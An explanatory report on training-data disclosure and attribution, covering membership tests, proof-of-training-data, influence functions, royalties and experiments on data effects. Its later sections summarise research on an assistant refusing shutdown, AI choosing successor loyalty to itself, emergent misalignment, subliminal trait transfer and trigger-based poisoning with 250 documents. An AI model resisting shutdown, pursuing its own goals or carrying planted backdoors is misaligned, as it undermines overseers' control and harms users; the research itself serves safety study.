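An author can learn almost nothing about whether a model trained on a book from its failure to reproduce that book. Pythia 12B trained on *Harry Potter* and both Llama models trained on *Sandman Slim*, yet each had memorised less than half a percent of the book in question. The result also depends on how the tester prompts the model. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

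A commercial model may also have memorised text that its safeguards stop it from reproducing. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of Harry Potter, so its 4% may reflect the safeguards more than the contents of its weights. Developers have good reasons to stop their chatbots from reciting books, but doing so also removes the best evidence outsiders can get.

### Checking a developer's records

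Developers could instead prove that their statements are true. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a procedure for this called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives an auditor the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor then checks whether this data could have produced those checkpoints.

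One check relies on a model usually remembering a text best just after training on it. If the developer claims that the model trained on certain documents between the ninth and tenth checkpoints, the model's loss on those documents should drop at the tenth. The auditor can test this on a 1% sample. If the loss doesn't drop, the developer may have skipped those documents or invented the checkpoint.

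The auditor can also repeat a short stretch of training and compare the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. Hardware introduces small differences, but a large difference suggests that the developer used other data. Repeating training is expensive, so the auditor repeats only a few stretches, chosen at random or because the weights changed suspiciously fast.

A dishonest developer might instead search for a false dataset that leads to the same weights. To prevent this, the procedure requires the developer to derive the order of the data from the data itself, using a function that turns any file into a short code. Changing one character changes the code and therefore the order, which would no longer match the checkpoints.

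Choi and colleagues estimate that their new checks take 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any stretches of training that are rerun. Their main experiments used a small model with 124 million parameters. When they secretly added 5% more data, in the form of computer code, to one stretch between checkpoints, they could detect the addition from the model's weights.

Each stretch contained about 490 million tokens, so an addition of 5% equals roughly 185 novels. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and therefore can't yet detect copyright violations. An auditor can test for the documents on the developer's list but can't know which documents the list omits. An author could supply her own novel to test, but that test would have the same weaknesses as any other membership test.

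The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning either, because that data is generated during training and the developer can't fix its order beforehand. The auditor also needs suitable hardware and must keep the developer's secrets.

Cryptography could help with secrecy, because a zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer locks in a digital record of its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then ask questions, such as whether the data contains a certain book, and verify the answers. In principle, authors could use such a system to query training data without having to take the answers on trust.

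The obstacle is the amount of computation required. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes proofs of the whole training process as generally impractical for large language models, and proposes proving where a model's dataset came from without proving the training process itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) also avoids proving the training, and instead certifies how well a finished model predicts text that an auditor has chosen, without revealing the weights. This would give a tester a trustworthy loss figure for a private model, but she would still have to decide whether the loss was low enough to suggest that the text was in the training data.

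Even a perfect proof would cover only what is in the files, so it could not settle questions about licences.

### Which false statements someone could catch

The table applies these methods to statements companies might make under the bills. The last column is for an investigator who has the developer's full data and training records.

| False statement | Could outsiders catch it? | Could an investigator with the records? |
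|---|---|---|
| A notice under the CLEAR Act omits a registered novel | Occasionally, if the model recites long passages that nobody quotes | Yes, by searching the data |
| The notice omits a newspaper's whole archive | Sometimes, by testing many articles together or finding planted markers | Yes |
| A company denies training on users' conversations | Only if users planted markers and the model learned them | Yes |
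| A company reports pirated books as licensed | No, because the text is the same | Yes, with contracts and download logs |
| A summary overstates the share of English text | Not reliably | Yes, by counting |

The entries in the last column are optimistic. An auditor who repeats some of the training might notice if the developer withholds a large part of its data, but would probably miss the omission of a single novel unless it was mentioned in an email or a download log.

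Authors have the best chance of catching an omission if their works are very famous or they planted markers in them beforehand. Academic researchers can do more, but mainly with open-weight models. Other cases require the legal power to demand records. The FTC could investigate a false summary under H.R. 8094, and an author who sues can use discovery. The TRAIN Act's subpoena would let her demand records before suing, though she would still depend on the developer to search honestly.

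A vague statement may be impossible to disprove. Northfield's imaginary summary for Heron lists "public web pages" among its sources. If Heron reproduced three chapters of a novel, the novelist would have good evidence that Northfield had trained on her book. But this would not prove the summary false, because Northfield could have collected the chapters from a pirate site that anyone can visit.

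## Tracing an output back to training data

Even a confirmed list of sources doesn't show which of them produced a particular output. Suppose Northfield admits that it trained Heron on a certain travel guide, and Heron then answers that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The guide contains that fact, but so do thousands of other pages in the training data, so Heron would almost certainly have given the same answer without the guide.

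People use the word "attribution" for three different things:

- **Matching.** The training data contains the same words as the output.
- **Influence.** The output would have been different, or less likely, if the developer had left an item out.
- **Support.** A training document states the same fact as the output.

If a model answers that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, a page that describes Kraków as "once the capital of Poland" matches some of the answer's words but doesn't support it. An encyclopedia article may support it in entirely different words. A page of Polish train times contains nothing about capitals, but training on it may make the model slightly more likely to write "Warsaw".

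### Matching the words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the whole training corpus of Ai2's open models for text that matches parts of a model's answer word for word. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model, that corpus includes all data from pretraining through post-training, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

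The tool is fast because Ai2 prepares an index in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, like words in a dictionary. A program can find any phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 halvings for 4.6 trillion entries. For each position in the answer, the program finds the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the data. It keeps the longest and most unusual runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

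A match shows that the developer trained the model on a document containing those words. This is much stronger evidence than a membership test usually provides, because anyone can open the document and read it. In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle dates from the 1962 World's Fair. A user could open a matching page, find its web address and decide whether to trust the source.

A match doesn't establish that the model got the words from the matching document. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output or as a citation for it. In another of their examples, the model solved a competition problem that involved counting the ways to choose 4 things from 10. The calculation, with its answer of 210, appeared word for word in the post-training data, but the model may still have done the arithmetic itself. If a phrase is common, thousands of documents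 may contain it, and the tool shows ten of them at random.

Finding no match proves little, because a paraphrase or translation may share no long phrase with its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke a long match into short ones that many files share, so the true source no longer ranked first. A method based on fingerprints performed much better on the renamed code.

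Matching also tends to find the source of an answer's wording, which may have little to do with the reasons for the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on moral judgements by an OLMo 2 model. About 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the gap. But even a million matches for the word "wrong" wouldn't explain why the model chose it over "acceptable".

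### Influence and how to estimate it

Researchers call influence in this sense the leave-one-out effect. If f is the loss on a test sentence, the effect of a training item z is

f(model trained without z) − f(model trained with z)

A positive result means the model predicts the sentence worse when trained without z. Measuring this directly takes one training run for each item. For the web documents in Olmo 3 alone, that would be more than three billion runs.

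Influence functions, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s, estimate the effect without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give a formula equivalent to

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Its parts are:

- θ is the trained model's weights.
- L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the training item z.
- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of that loss, a list with one number for each weight. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases.
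- ∇f(θ) is the same kind of list for the test loss. The raised T turns it on its side, so that multiplying it by another list means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.
- H is the Hessian, a square table of how each entry in the gradient of the average training loss changes as each weight changes.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. It converts a push on the weights into the distance they would move.

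I(z) is the rate at which the test loss changes as z's weight in training increases. Each of the N training items has a weight of 1/N in the average training loss, so removing z changes its weight by −1/N. The estimated change in the test loss is therefore −I(z)/N.

### An example with one weight

Consider a model that has a single weight, θ, and always predicts θ. Its training data is 1, 2 and 6, and its loss on a number z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)². Training sets θ to 3, the mean. If the test value is 6, the test loss is ½(3 − 6)² = 4.5.

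To estimate how much the 6 in the training data helped, start with the gradients. The gradient of the loss on a number z is θ − z, which is −3 for the training item and also −3 for the test value. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient rises by 1 whenever θ does. So

I = −(−3) × 1 × (−3) = −9

Removing the 6 changes its share of the training loss by −1/3, so the test loss should rise by (−9) × (−1/3) = 3.

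Retraining on 1 and 2 gives their mean, 1.5, and a test loss of ½(1.5 − 6)² = 10.125. The actual rise in loss is 5.625, nearly twice the estimate.

The estimate is too low because the formula uses the slopes at θ = 3 however far θ moves. It predicts that removing the 6 will move θ down by 1, but θ really moves by 1.5. Each training number holds θ near it like a spring, and the formula still includes the 6's resistance after removing it. The test loss also gets steeper as θ moves away from 6, which the formula leaves out.

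Both errors shrink when the item is a small part of the data. With 1,000 copies each of 1, 2 and 6, removing one 6 raises the test loss by 0.0030015, and the estimate is 0.003. But removing all 1,000 sixes brings back the original gap, since the estimates add up to 3 and the actual rise is 5.625. So the formula is more reliable for one page than for a publisher's whole archive, although the publisher probably cares more about the archive.

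The formula also assumes that training has reached the one set of weights with the lowest loss, but a language model may have many such sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the standard fixes make the formula estimate something other than the leave-one-out effect. Grosse and colleagues explain that it instead approximates how the finished model would respond if it were adjusted slightly towards or away from an item while staying close to its current weights and outputs. Retraining also gives slightly different results each time, because the starting weights and data order are usually random, and this variation can hide the effect of a single page.

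The Hessian is also far too large to calculate. For a model with 52 billion weights, it would have 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so researchers use a much simpler approximation.

### Early results on large models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto applied influence functions to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied this way was an image model with 300 million parameters. For most of its results, the team searched at least 10 million passages, a fraction of the pretraining data.

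One output in the study was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared phrases with the refusal. One was a news article about Israeli politics that happened to contain the words "continue existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. The scene shared few words with the refusal, so a search for matching text would probably have missed it.

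For eight outputs of the largest model, no passage had an influence above 1, the level that would multiply the output's probability by about 2.7. Few exceeded 0.1, the level that would raise it by about a tenth. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to produce these outputs from many passages together.

They also found that a passage had a significant influence only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. For example, when a model completes "The first President of the United States was", a page that names George Washington before describing his office would have little influence by this measure, even though it supports the answer.

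Retraining such large models for comparison would have cost too much, so the team checked its estimates against the nudge calculation, using an 810-million-parameter language model and several smaller networks. The analysis covered only pretraining, so it can't show how post-training made an assistant more likely to give one answer than another.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched all 160 billion tokens of C4, the pretraining corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, calculates a gradient for every passage, compresses it to about 65,000 numbers, and compares it with the compressed gradient for an output. They tested it on 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in.

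The TrackStar researchers measured a retrieved passage's influence by training the finished model on it for one more step and recording how much more likely the right answer became. They compared TrackStar with BM25, which uses no information about the model and matches passages only by shared words.

| | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
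| Average rise in the probability of the right answer | 0.83 percentage points | 2.11 percentage points |

The passages that most influence an answer are therefore often not the ones that state the fact. For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, TrackStar's top passage was a recording credit for an orchestra from Amsterdam. Other passages contained clues. For a prompt about a man's native language, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam, which suggests Dutch. Some results were noise, such as a podcast about comics and gaming that ranked first for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

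Training the finished model for one more step on a passage is an imperfect measure of that passage's influence, because it shows only what the passage can still add. A passage that taught the model a fact early in training may have nothing left to add. Chang and colleagues also found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap between influential passages and those that state the fact may be smaller in current commercial models.

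The study also showed that a method that does well in a small test may not do well in a large one. An earlier method called TRAK scored 0.401 at finding a supporting sentence among about 300 candidates, but 0.001 among 19.6 million sentences. A score of 1 would mean that a supporting sentence always ranked first.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two ways of scoring attribution methods. Researchers can check whether a method ranks known supporting examples first, as in the test of BM25 and TrackStar. They can also retrain the model many times, each time leaving out a different random portion of the training data, and compare the test losses the method predicted with the actual ones. In this second test, the score is the correlation between the ranking of the predicted losses and the ranking of the actual losses.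 A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, work backwards through every step of training to calculate exactly how the test loss depends on each item's share of the training loss. They tested the method on the fine-tuning of a 2-billion-parameter model, removing a random 1% of the examples each time. Its predictions scored 0.97, close to perfect, while two leading methods did no better than guessing. They kept the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so random variation between runs couldn't affect the comparison. The predictions got worse when they removed as much as 20% of the data, because the method still extends a straight line from the current slopes, as in the example with three numbers.

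The main drawback is that each output needs its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), a follow-up, describes the computation as comparable to that of training. One calculation covers every training item, so the method can be worthwhile for a small fine-tuning run. For the pretraining of the largest K2-Horizon model, three to five times the training computation would be about 1.0 to 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, so explaining one answer would take at least as much computation as H.R. 8094's threshold for an entire model.

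To test less compute-intensive attribution methods on small models, Sindlinger and colleagues removed all training sentences with a certain feature, retrained the model, and kept the test questions that only the original model got right. A good attribution method should trace those answers to the removed sentences. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results had the relevant feature. For sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, although BM25, a keyword search method, found them every time. For facts, the figure was at most 35%.

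Many of the other results were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself".

The experiment also showed that a model can get a fact right without training on a sentence that states it. A model trained on Wikipedia gave correct answers for about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the researchers thought it had a fair chance to learn. The researchers then removed sentences that mentioned both parts of one of those 660 facts, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one part, and retrained the model. It still got about 400 of the 660 right. The filter may have missed some sentences, but some of the correct answers probably also came from indirect evidence, and those may not trace back to any particular sentence.

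*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates for language models also corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

Good evidence is scarcer for image generators. *Content ARCs* (2025) reports that several techniques measure how closely a generated image resembles the training images, but that techniques that try to measure what caused the output don't scale to billions of images. If an image generator produced a lighthouse much like the illustrator's drawing, a similarity score could show how close the two were, but not whether her drawing had contributed more than the thousands of other lighthouses in the data.

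### What tracing needs and what the bills would supply

The first four rows of this table show what each method requires. The last four show what the federal bills would make developers disclose.

| | Training data | Weights | Checkpoints and order of the data | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching (OLMoTrace) | All of it | Not needed | Not needed | One server without GPUs, with 40 terabytes of storage |
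| Estimated influence (TrackStar) | All of it | Final weights | Final checkpoint | At least one pass through the data, and an 87-terabyte index for 160 billion tokens |
| Exact influence (MAGIC) | All of it | Starting weights | Needed for every step | Three to five times the cost of training, for each output |
| Leave-one-out retraining | All of it | Starting weights | Order of the data | One training run for each item |
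| H.R. 8094 | Summary of sources | None | None | The amount the model needs |
| H.R. 7913 | Summary of works, and the address of any public dataset | None | None | None |
| CLEAR Act | Summary of each registered work | None | None | None |
| TRAIN Act | The owner's works, in confidence | None | None | None |

None of the bills would let an outsider use any of these methods on a private dataset. The TRAIN Act comes closest to providing data, but an author who received copies of her own book under it could already compare the book with an output without them. She would still lack the millions of other documents that might contain the same words.

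Publishing the weights wouldn't be enough either, because every method in the table needs the training data. This is why so much of the research uses models such as OLMo, whose developers publish both.

A developer could trace outputs itself without publishing its training data. OLMoTrace works for any model if the company running the tool has the full training data, so OpenAI or Northfield could offer a similar feature. They might not want to, since Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a tool makes copyrighted and personal material in the data easier to find. None of the bills would require developers to offer a tracing tool.

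Estimating influence would be harder, even for a developer. If TrackStar's index grew in proportion to the number of tokens, it would take up about 8,200 terabytes for a 15-trillion-token corpus. The developer would also have to rebuild the index for each new model, because the gradients it stores depend on the model's weights.

With synthetic data, an influence estimate would credit an AI-written paraphrase and not the web page it came from.

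### Paying creators by attribution

Many people who work on attribution hope to use it to pay creators. *Computational Copyright* (2023) notes that AI companies mostly license training data for a flat fee, so a musician earns the same however often a model draws on her songs. A royalty would grow with use. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that payments could also encourage people to create what users want to know about. According to *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025), a lab could calculate royalties internally, without giving the public access to its attribution system. Labs would probably find this attractive if courts ruled that training requires permission, because they could pay as people used the model instead of negotiating fees in advance.

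Music companies are already investing in tracing AI outputs back to training data. Warner Music agreed in June 2026 to buy Sureel AI as part of an effort to get artists and songwriters credited and paid when AI uses their work, according to RTTNews' *Warner Music Group To Buy Sureel AI*. Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) reports that SOCAN, a Canadian organisation that collects royalties, is helping develop tools for consent, attribution and reporting.

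Complete Music Update (2026) describes a method from Sony in which researchers make a model "unlearn" a generated song and then check which training tracks this affected most. The method gives each track a score, but not the percentage for each artist that a royalty system would need.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, tested whether attribution scores are accurate enough to base payments on. They trained music generators, removed one creator's whole catalogue at a time, and compared the actual effect with the scores. One experiment used recordings from 22 catalogues and the other used melodies and harmonies from 100. For each creator, they calculated how informative the scores were:

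informativeness = Cov(score, true contribution) / Var(score)

Cov (covariance) measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and Var (variance) measures how much the score varies. The result is 1 if a rise in the score reflects an equal rise in the true contribution, and 0 if the score reveals nothing about it. Their benchmark sets the royalty rate at this informativeness divided by the creator's risk aversion. If a creator's risk aversion is 2, an informativeness of 0.9 gives a royalty rate of 45%, and 0.1 gives 5%. A fixed fee makes up the rest of the payment.

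In the audio experiment, the scores were so noisy that fixed fees were better for nearly all the creators. With one method, the scores for 6 of the 22 creators tended to rise as their true contribution fell. Two methods could also rank creators similarly but give them scores that differed by orders of magnitude. That difference wouldn't matter for a chart of the most influential artists, but it would matter for payments, which depend on the scores themselves.

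The benchmark is relatively favourable to royalties because it treats matching payments to contributions as a goal. In the same model, a platform that cared only about profit would always choose a fixed fee, since paying royalties would mean compensating creators for an unpredictable income.

Even with better measurements, someone would still have to decide what counts as a fair share. If forty newspapers report the same fact, removing any one of them changes the model very little, so paying each newspaper for this "leave-one-out" effect would give all forty almost nothing. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes using Shapley values, which average how much a contributor adds to every possible combination of the others. The forty newspapers would then share the credit. But calculating Shapley values exactly requires the value of a separate model for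 each combination, or about 4.2 million models for 22 catalogues.

Creators would also have to agree on which kind of attribution to base payment on. If royalties were based on influence, some of the money for the Munich Symphony Orchestra answer would go to whoever wrote the Amsterdam recording credit. Someone who thinks payment should reflect what shaped the model might accept that, but a journalist who had written a history of the Munich orchestra probably wouldn't. Royalties based on support would suit the journalist better, but she would be paid even if the model had learned nothing from her article.

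Influence scores might also be easy to exploit. Sindlinger and colleagues found that their scoring gave extra weight to very short texts, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Chang and colleagues found that long, repetitive passages could score highly because small similarities added up. A website paid royalties based on either kind of score would have a reason to publish such text in bulk. Companies could manipulate the results too. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that best suits their claim.

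A high score wouldn't show that anyone had broken the law, either. Musicologize points out that a song could score "4% Billy Joel" and infringe no copyright, because the resemblance may be in elements that copyright doesn't protect. Companies can still agree by contract to pay for influence, but an artist named in a royalty report would need other evidence to sue.

For now, the evidence favours simpler payments. Musicologize reports that ElevenLabs shares revenue with artists whose catalogues it trains on and that LANDR pays artists pro rata. A company can divide a pool of money according to the number of works or minutes of music it used, without estimating how much each work contributed to a particular song. People can check this calculation, but for the same amount of music it pays an artist whose work had no effect on the model as much as one whose style is widely copied.

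Creators in such a scheme would still need to know whether the company had counted all their works, and a CLEAR Act notice would help them check only the registered ones.

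## Experiments on how data changes behaviour

Influence estimates predict how a model would behave if its developer had used different training data. Several teams have instead changed the data, trained new models and compared the results. In some of these experiments, a reader could have predicted the results from a good description of the data, but in others, models trained on data that fitted the same description behaved very differently.

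### Removing a subject from the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model by removing text about it from the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, mostly from web pages in one public dataset. They trained one model on all the data. For another, a program removed every document that contained at least two words from a list of specialist terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They repeated some of the remaining text so that both models trained on the same number of tokens.

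The team tested the models with public multiple-choice questions on harmless biology related to weapons. It did not test whether either model could help someone build a weapon. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the original questions right, so the team removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a second test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

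| | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Biology questions, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

The filtered model did no better than chance on the second test, since guessing would score about 25% on the biology questions. The filtered models also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the knowledge. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web.

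The two models would have had the same list of sources, but one sentence about the filter would have let a reader predict how they differed. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how well the filtering worked.

Filtering training data may work less well on general tendencies, such as using toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, while a tendency doesn't depend on particular facts.

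### Adding stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. They compared four models of the same size as O'Brien's, which differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The first used ordinary web data. The second used web data from which a filter had removed most documents about AI, including fiction about hostile machines such as HAL 9000. The other two used ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a difficult choice. The AI behaves badly in one set of documents and well in the other.

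The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the team kept the rest separate to test whether any effect would spread to other situations. The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training.

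| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added, AI behaves badly | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added, AI behaves well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples changed the model's choices even in unfamiliar scenarios, while the bad ones had a small effect that didn't generalize. The same group of AI models wrote both sets of documents, so their writing habits probably don't explain the difference.

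A company could accurately describe the training data for both of the last two models as web pages plus 1% AI-generated text about AI, yet one model chose the bad action more than five times as often as the other. A reader would have to know what the AI does in the stories to predict this difference.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary data. But the model with extra bad examples now also behaved better than the ordinary one. Someone who had read a full and honest account of the pretraining data would probably have predicted the opposite. The team suggests that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour early on may be easier to train out of it.

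The timing of the added text also mattered. Adding the good examples only in the last 10% of training before post-training gave most of the benefit. A list of datasets wouldn't normally include when each one was used.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Someone who read the documents in the experiments on biology and AI stories would at least have known what they were about. But in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a "student" model trains on text from a "teacher" model and picks up one of the teacher's traits, although the text has no visible connection to that trait.

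Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed anything except properly formatted numbers. They trained a student model, which started as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the teacher's answers. They trained a control student on numbers from a model given no instruction. They then asked both students to name their favourite animal.

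Student models often picked up their teacher's preference, and the effect was stronger for politicians than for animals. One control student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student whose teacher favoured him.

The team trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's number lists from the control lists, and it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. More elaborate methods can do better. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites one study that inferred a teacher's trait from its data, and another that traced most of the effect to the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. An auditor would need to suspect a hidden trait before trying either method.

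Even someone who knows the teacher's trait can't reliably predict the student's. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in another model, Ministral 8B. Some Qwen students named elephants, dogs or tigers less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured those animals. In an experiment with 30 favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student's preference could shift more towards a related colour than towards the teacher's favourite.

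Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small addition to the model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with additions of a certain size and disappeared when the team trained all the weights. It also depended on the background instructions. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. The model's original rate was 9%.

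If Nief and colleagues are right, subliminal learning should matter less in pretraining, where developers adjust all the weights. But their experiments used small open models. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that a teacher model passes traits to a student most consistently when both come from the same base model. It also reports that a trait can pass between different models if the teacher's text covers many subjects. Disclosing that a model trained on "synthetic data" therefore helps little unless the disclosure also names the teacher, and preferably its base model.

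### Harmful answers in one field

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, they presented the same code as material for a security course, and most of the broader effect disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). An inventory of the code would therefore not have shown which model would give malicious answers more often.

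Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, also caused it. Correct advice in the same fields didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, give comparable figures for four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 answers about medicine, law or security. After training on subtly harmful answers, 17% to 35% of replies to unrelated questions were misaligned. After training on good answers, at most 0.42% were, or one reply in 240. "Medical questions and answers" would have been an accurate label for either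 medical dataset. Readers of a label that mentioned the errors would have expected bad medical advice, but probably not replies expressing a desire to rule the world.

The leading explanation is that the fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that they linked to toxic characters. Strengthening it made the normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking similar patterns throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misalignment from 27.7% to zero. If this explanation is right, the fine-tuning data brings out the behaviour, but the character comes from documents that a developer may have collected years earlier.

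Vetter and colleagues looked for those documents in a substitute corpus, because the models' pretraining data isn't public. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and "harmful agency". Fine-tuning on these pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on them did. The form of the text or the style of the model that wrote it must therefore matter as well as the subject.

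Later training can also undo the misalignment caused by insecure code, which Wang and colleagues removed with just 200 harmless examples. A company that disclosed the insecure code but not the later examples would make its model look worse than it was. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment varies from question to question, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear.

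Screening the data for safety doesn't necessarily prevent the effect. Vetter and colleagues used harmful answers that had passed a filter that removed overtly harmful responses and any that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous. These answers still made all four models misaligned.

### 250 documents in a corpus of billions

Data poisoning means deliberately placing documents in a model's training data to change its behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the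 smallest.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three novels. The table shows their share of the training data for two of the models, and the share they would make up of the largest K2-Horizon model's pretraining data.

| Training data | Share from 250 documents |
|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 0.00016% |
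| 15.1 trillion tokens (K2-Horizon, not tested) | 0.0000028% |

The documents' share of the training data is a poor measure of their influence here. If no other text contains the trigger phrase, the model can learn what should follow it only from those documents.

A summary of sources would never mention so few documents. A full list of works would include them, but their titles or addresses might look ordinary. An auditor who read 100,000 random documents from a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would have about a 0.6% chance of seeing at least one of them. But if someone noticed the strange behaviour first, a developer with good records could search the data for the trigger and find them all.

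Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect persists after realistic post-training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect. They also poisoned fine-tuning data, and again the number of harmful examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

### Behaviour that comes from rewards

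In reinforcement learning, a model can learn different behaviour from the same tasks if the developer changes the grader, the program that scores its attempts.

Wang and colleagues showed this with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained copies on questions about health, law, car maintenance and code, using one grader that rewarded accurate answers and another that rewarded inaccurate ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers caused broad misalignment in many of these areas. The model produced the bad answers itself rather than imitating examples, and the grader's scores made them more common. A score carries far less information than an example answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had some representation of the bad behaviour and that the reward determined whether it appeared.

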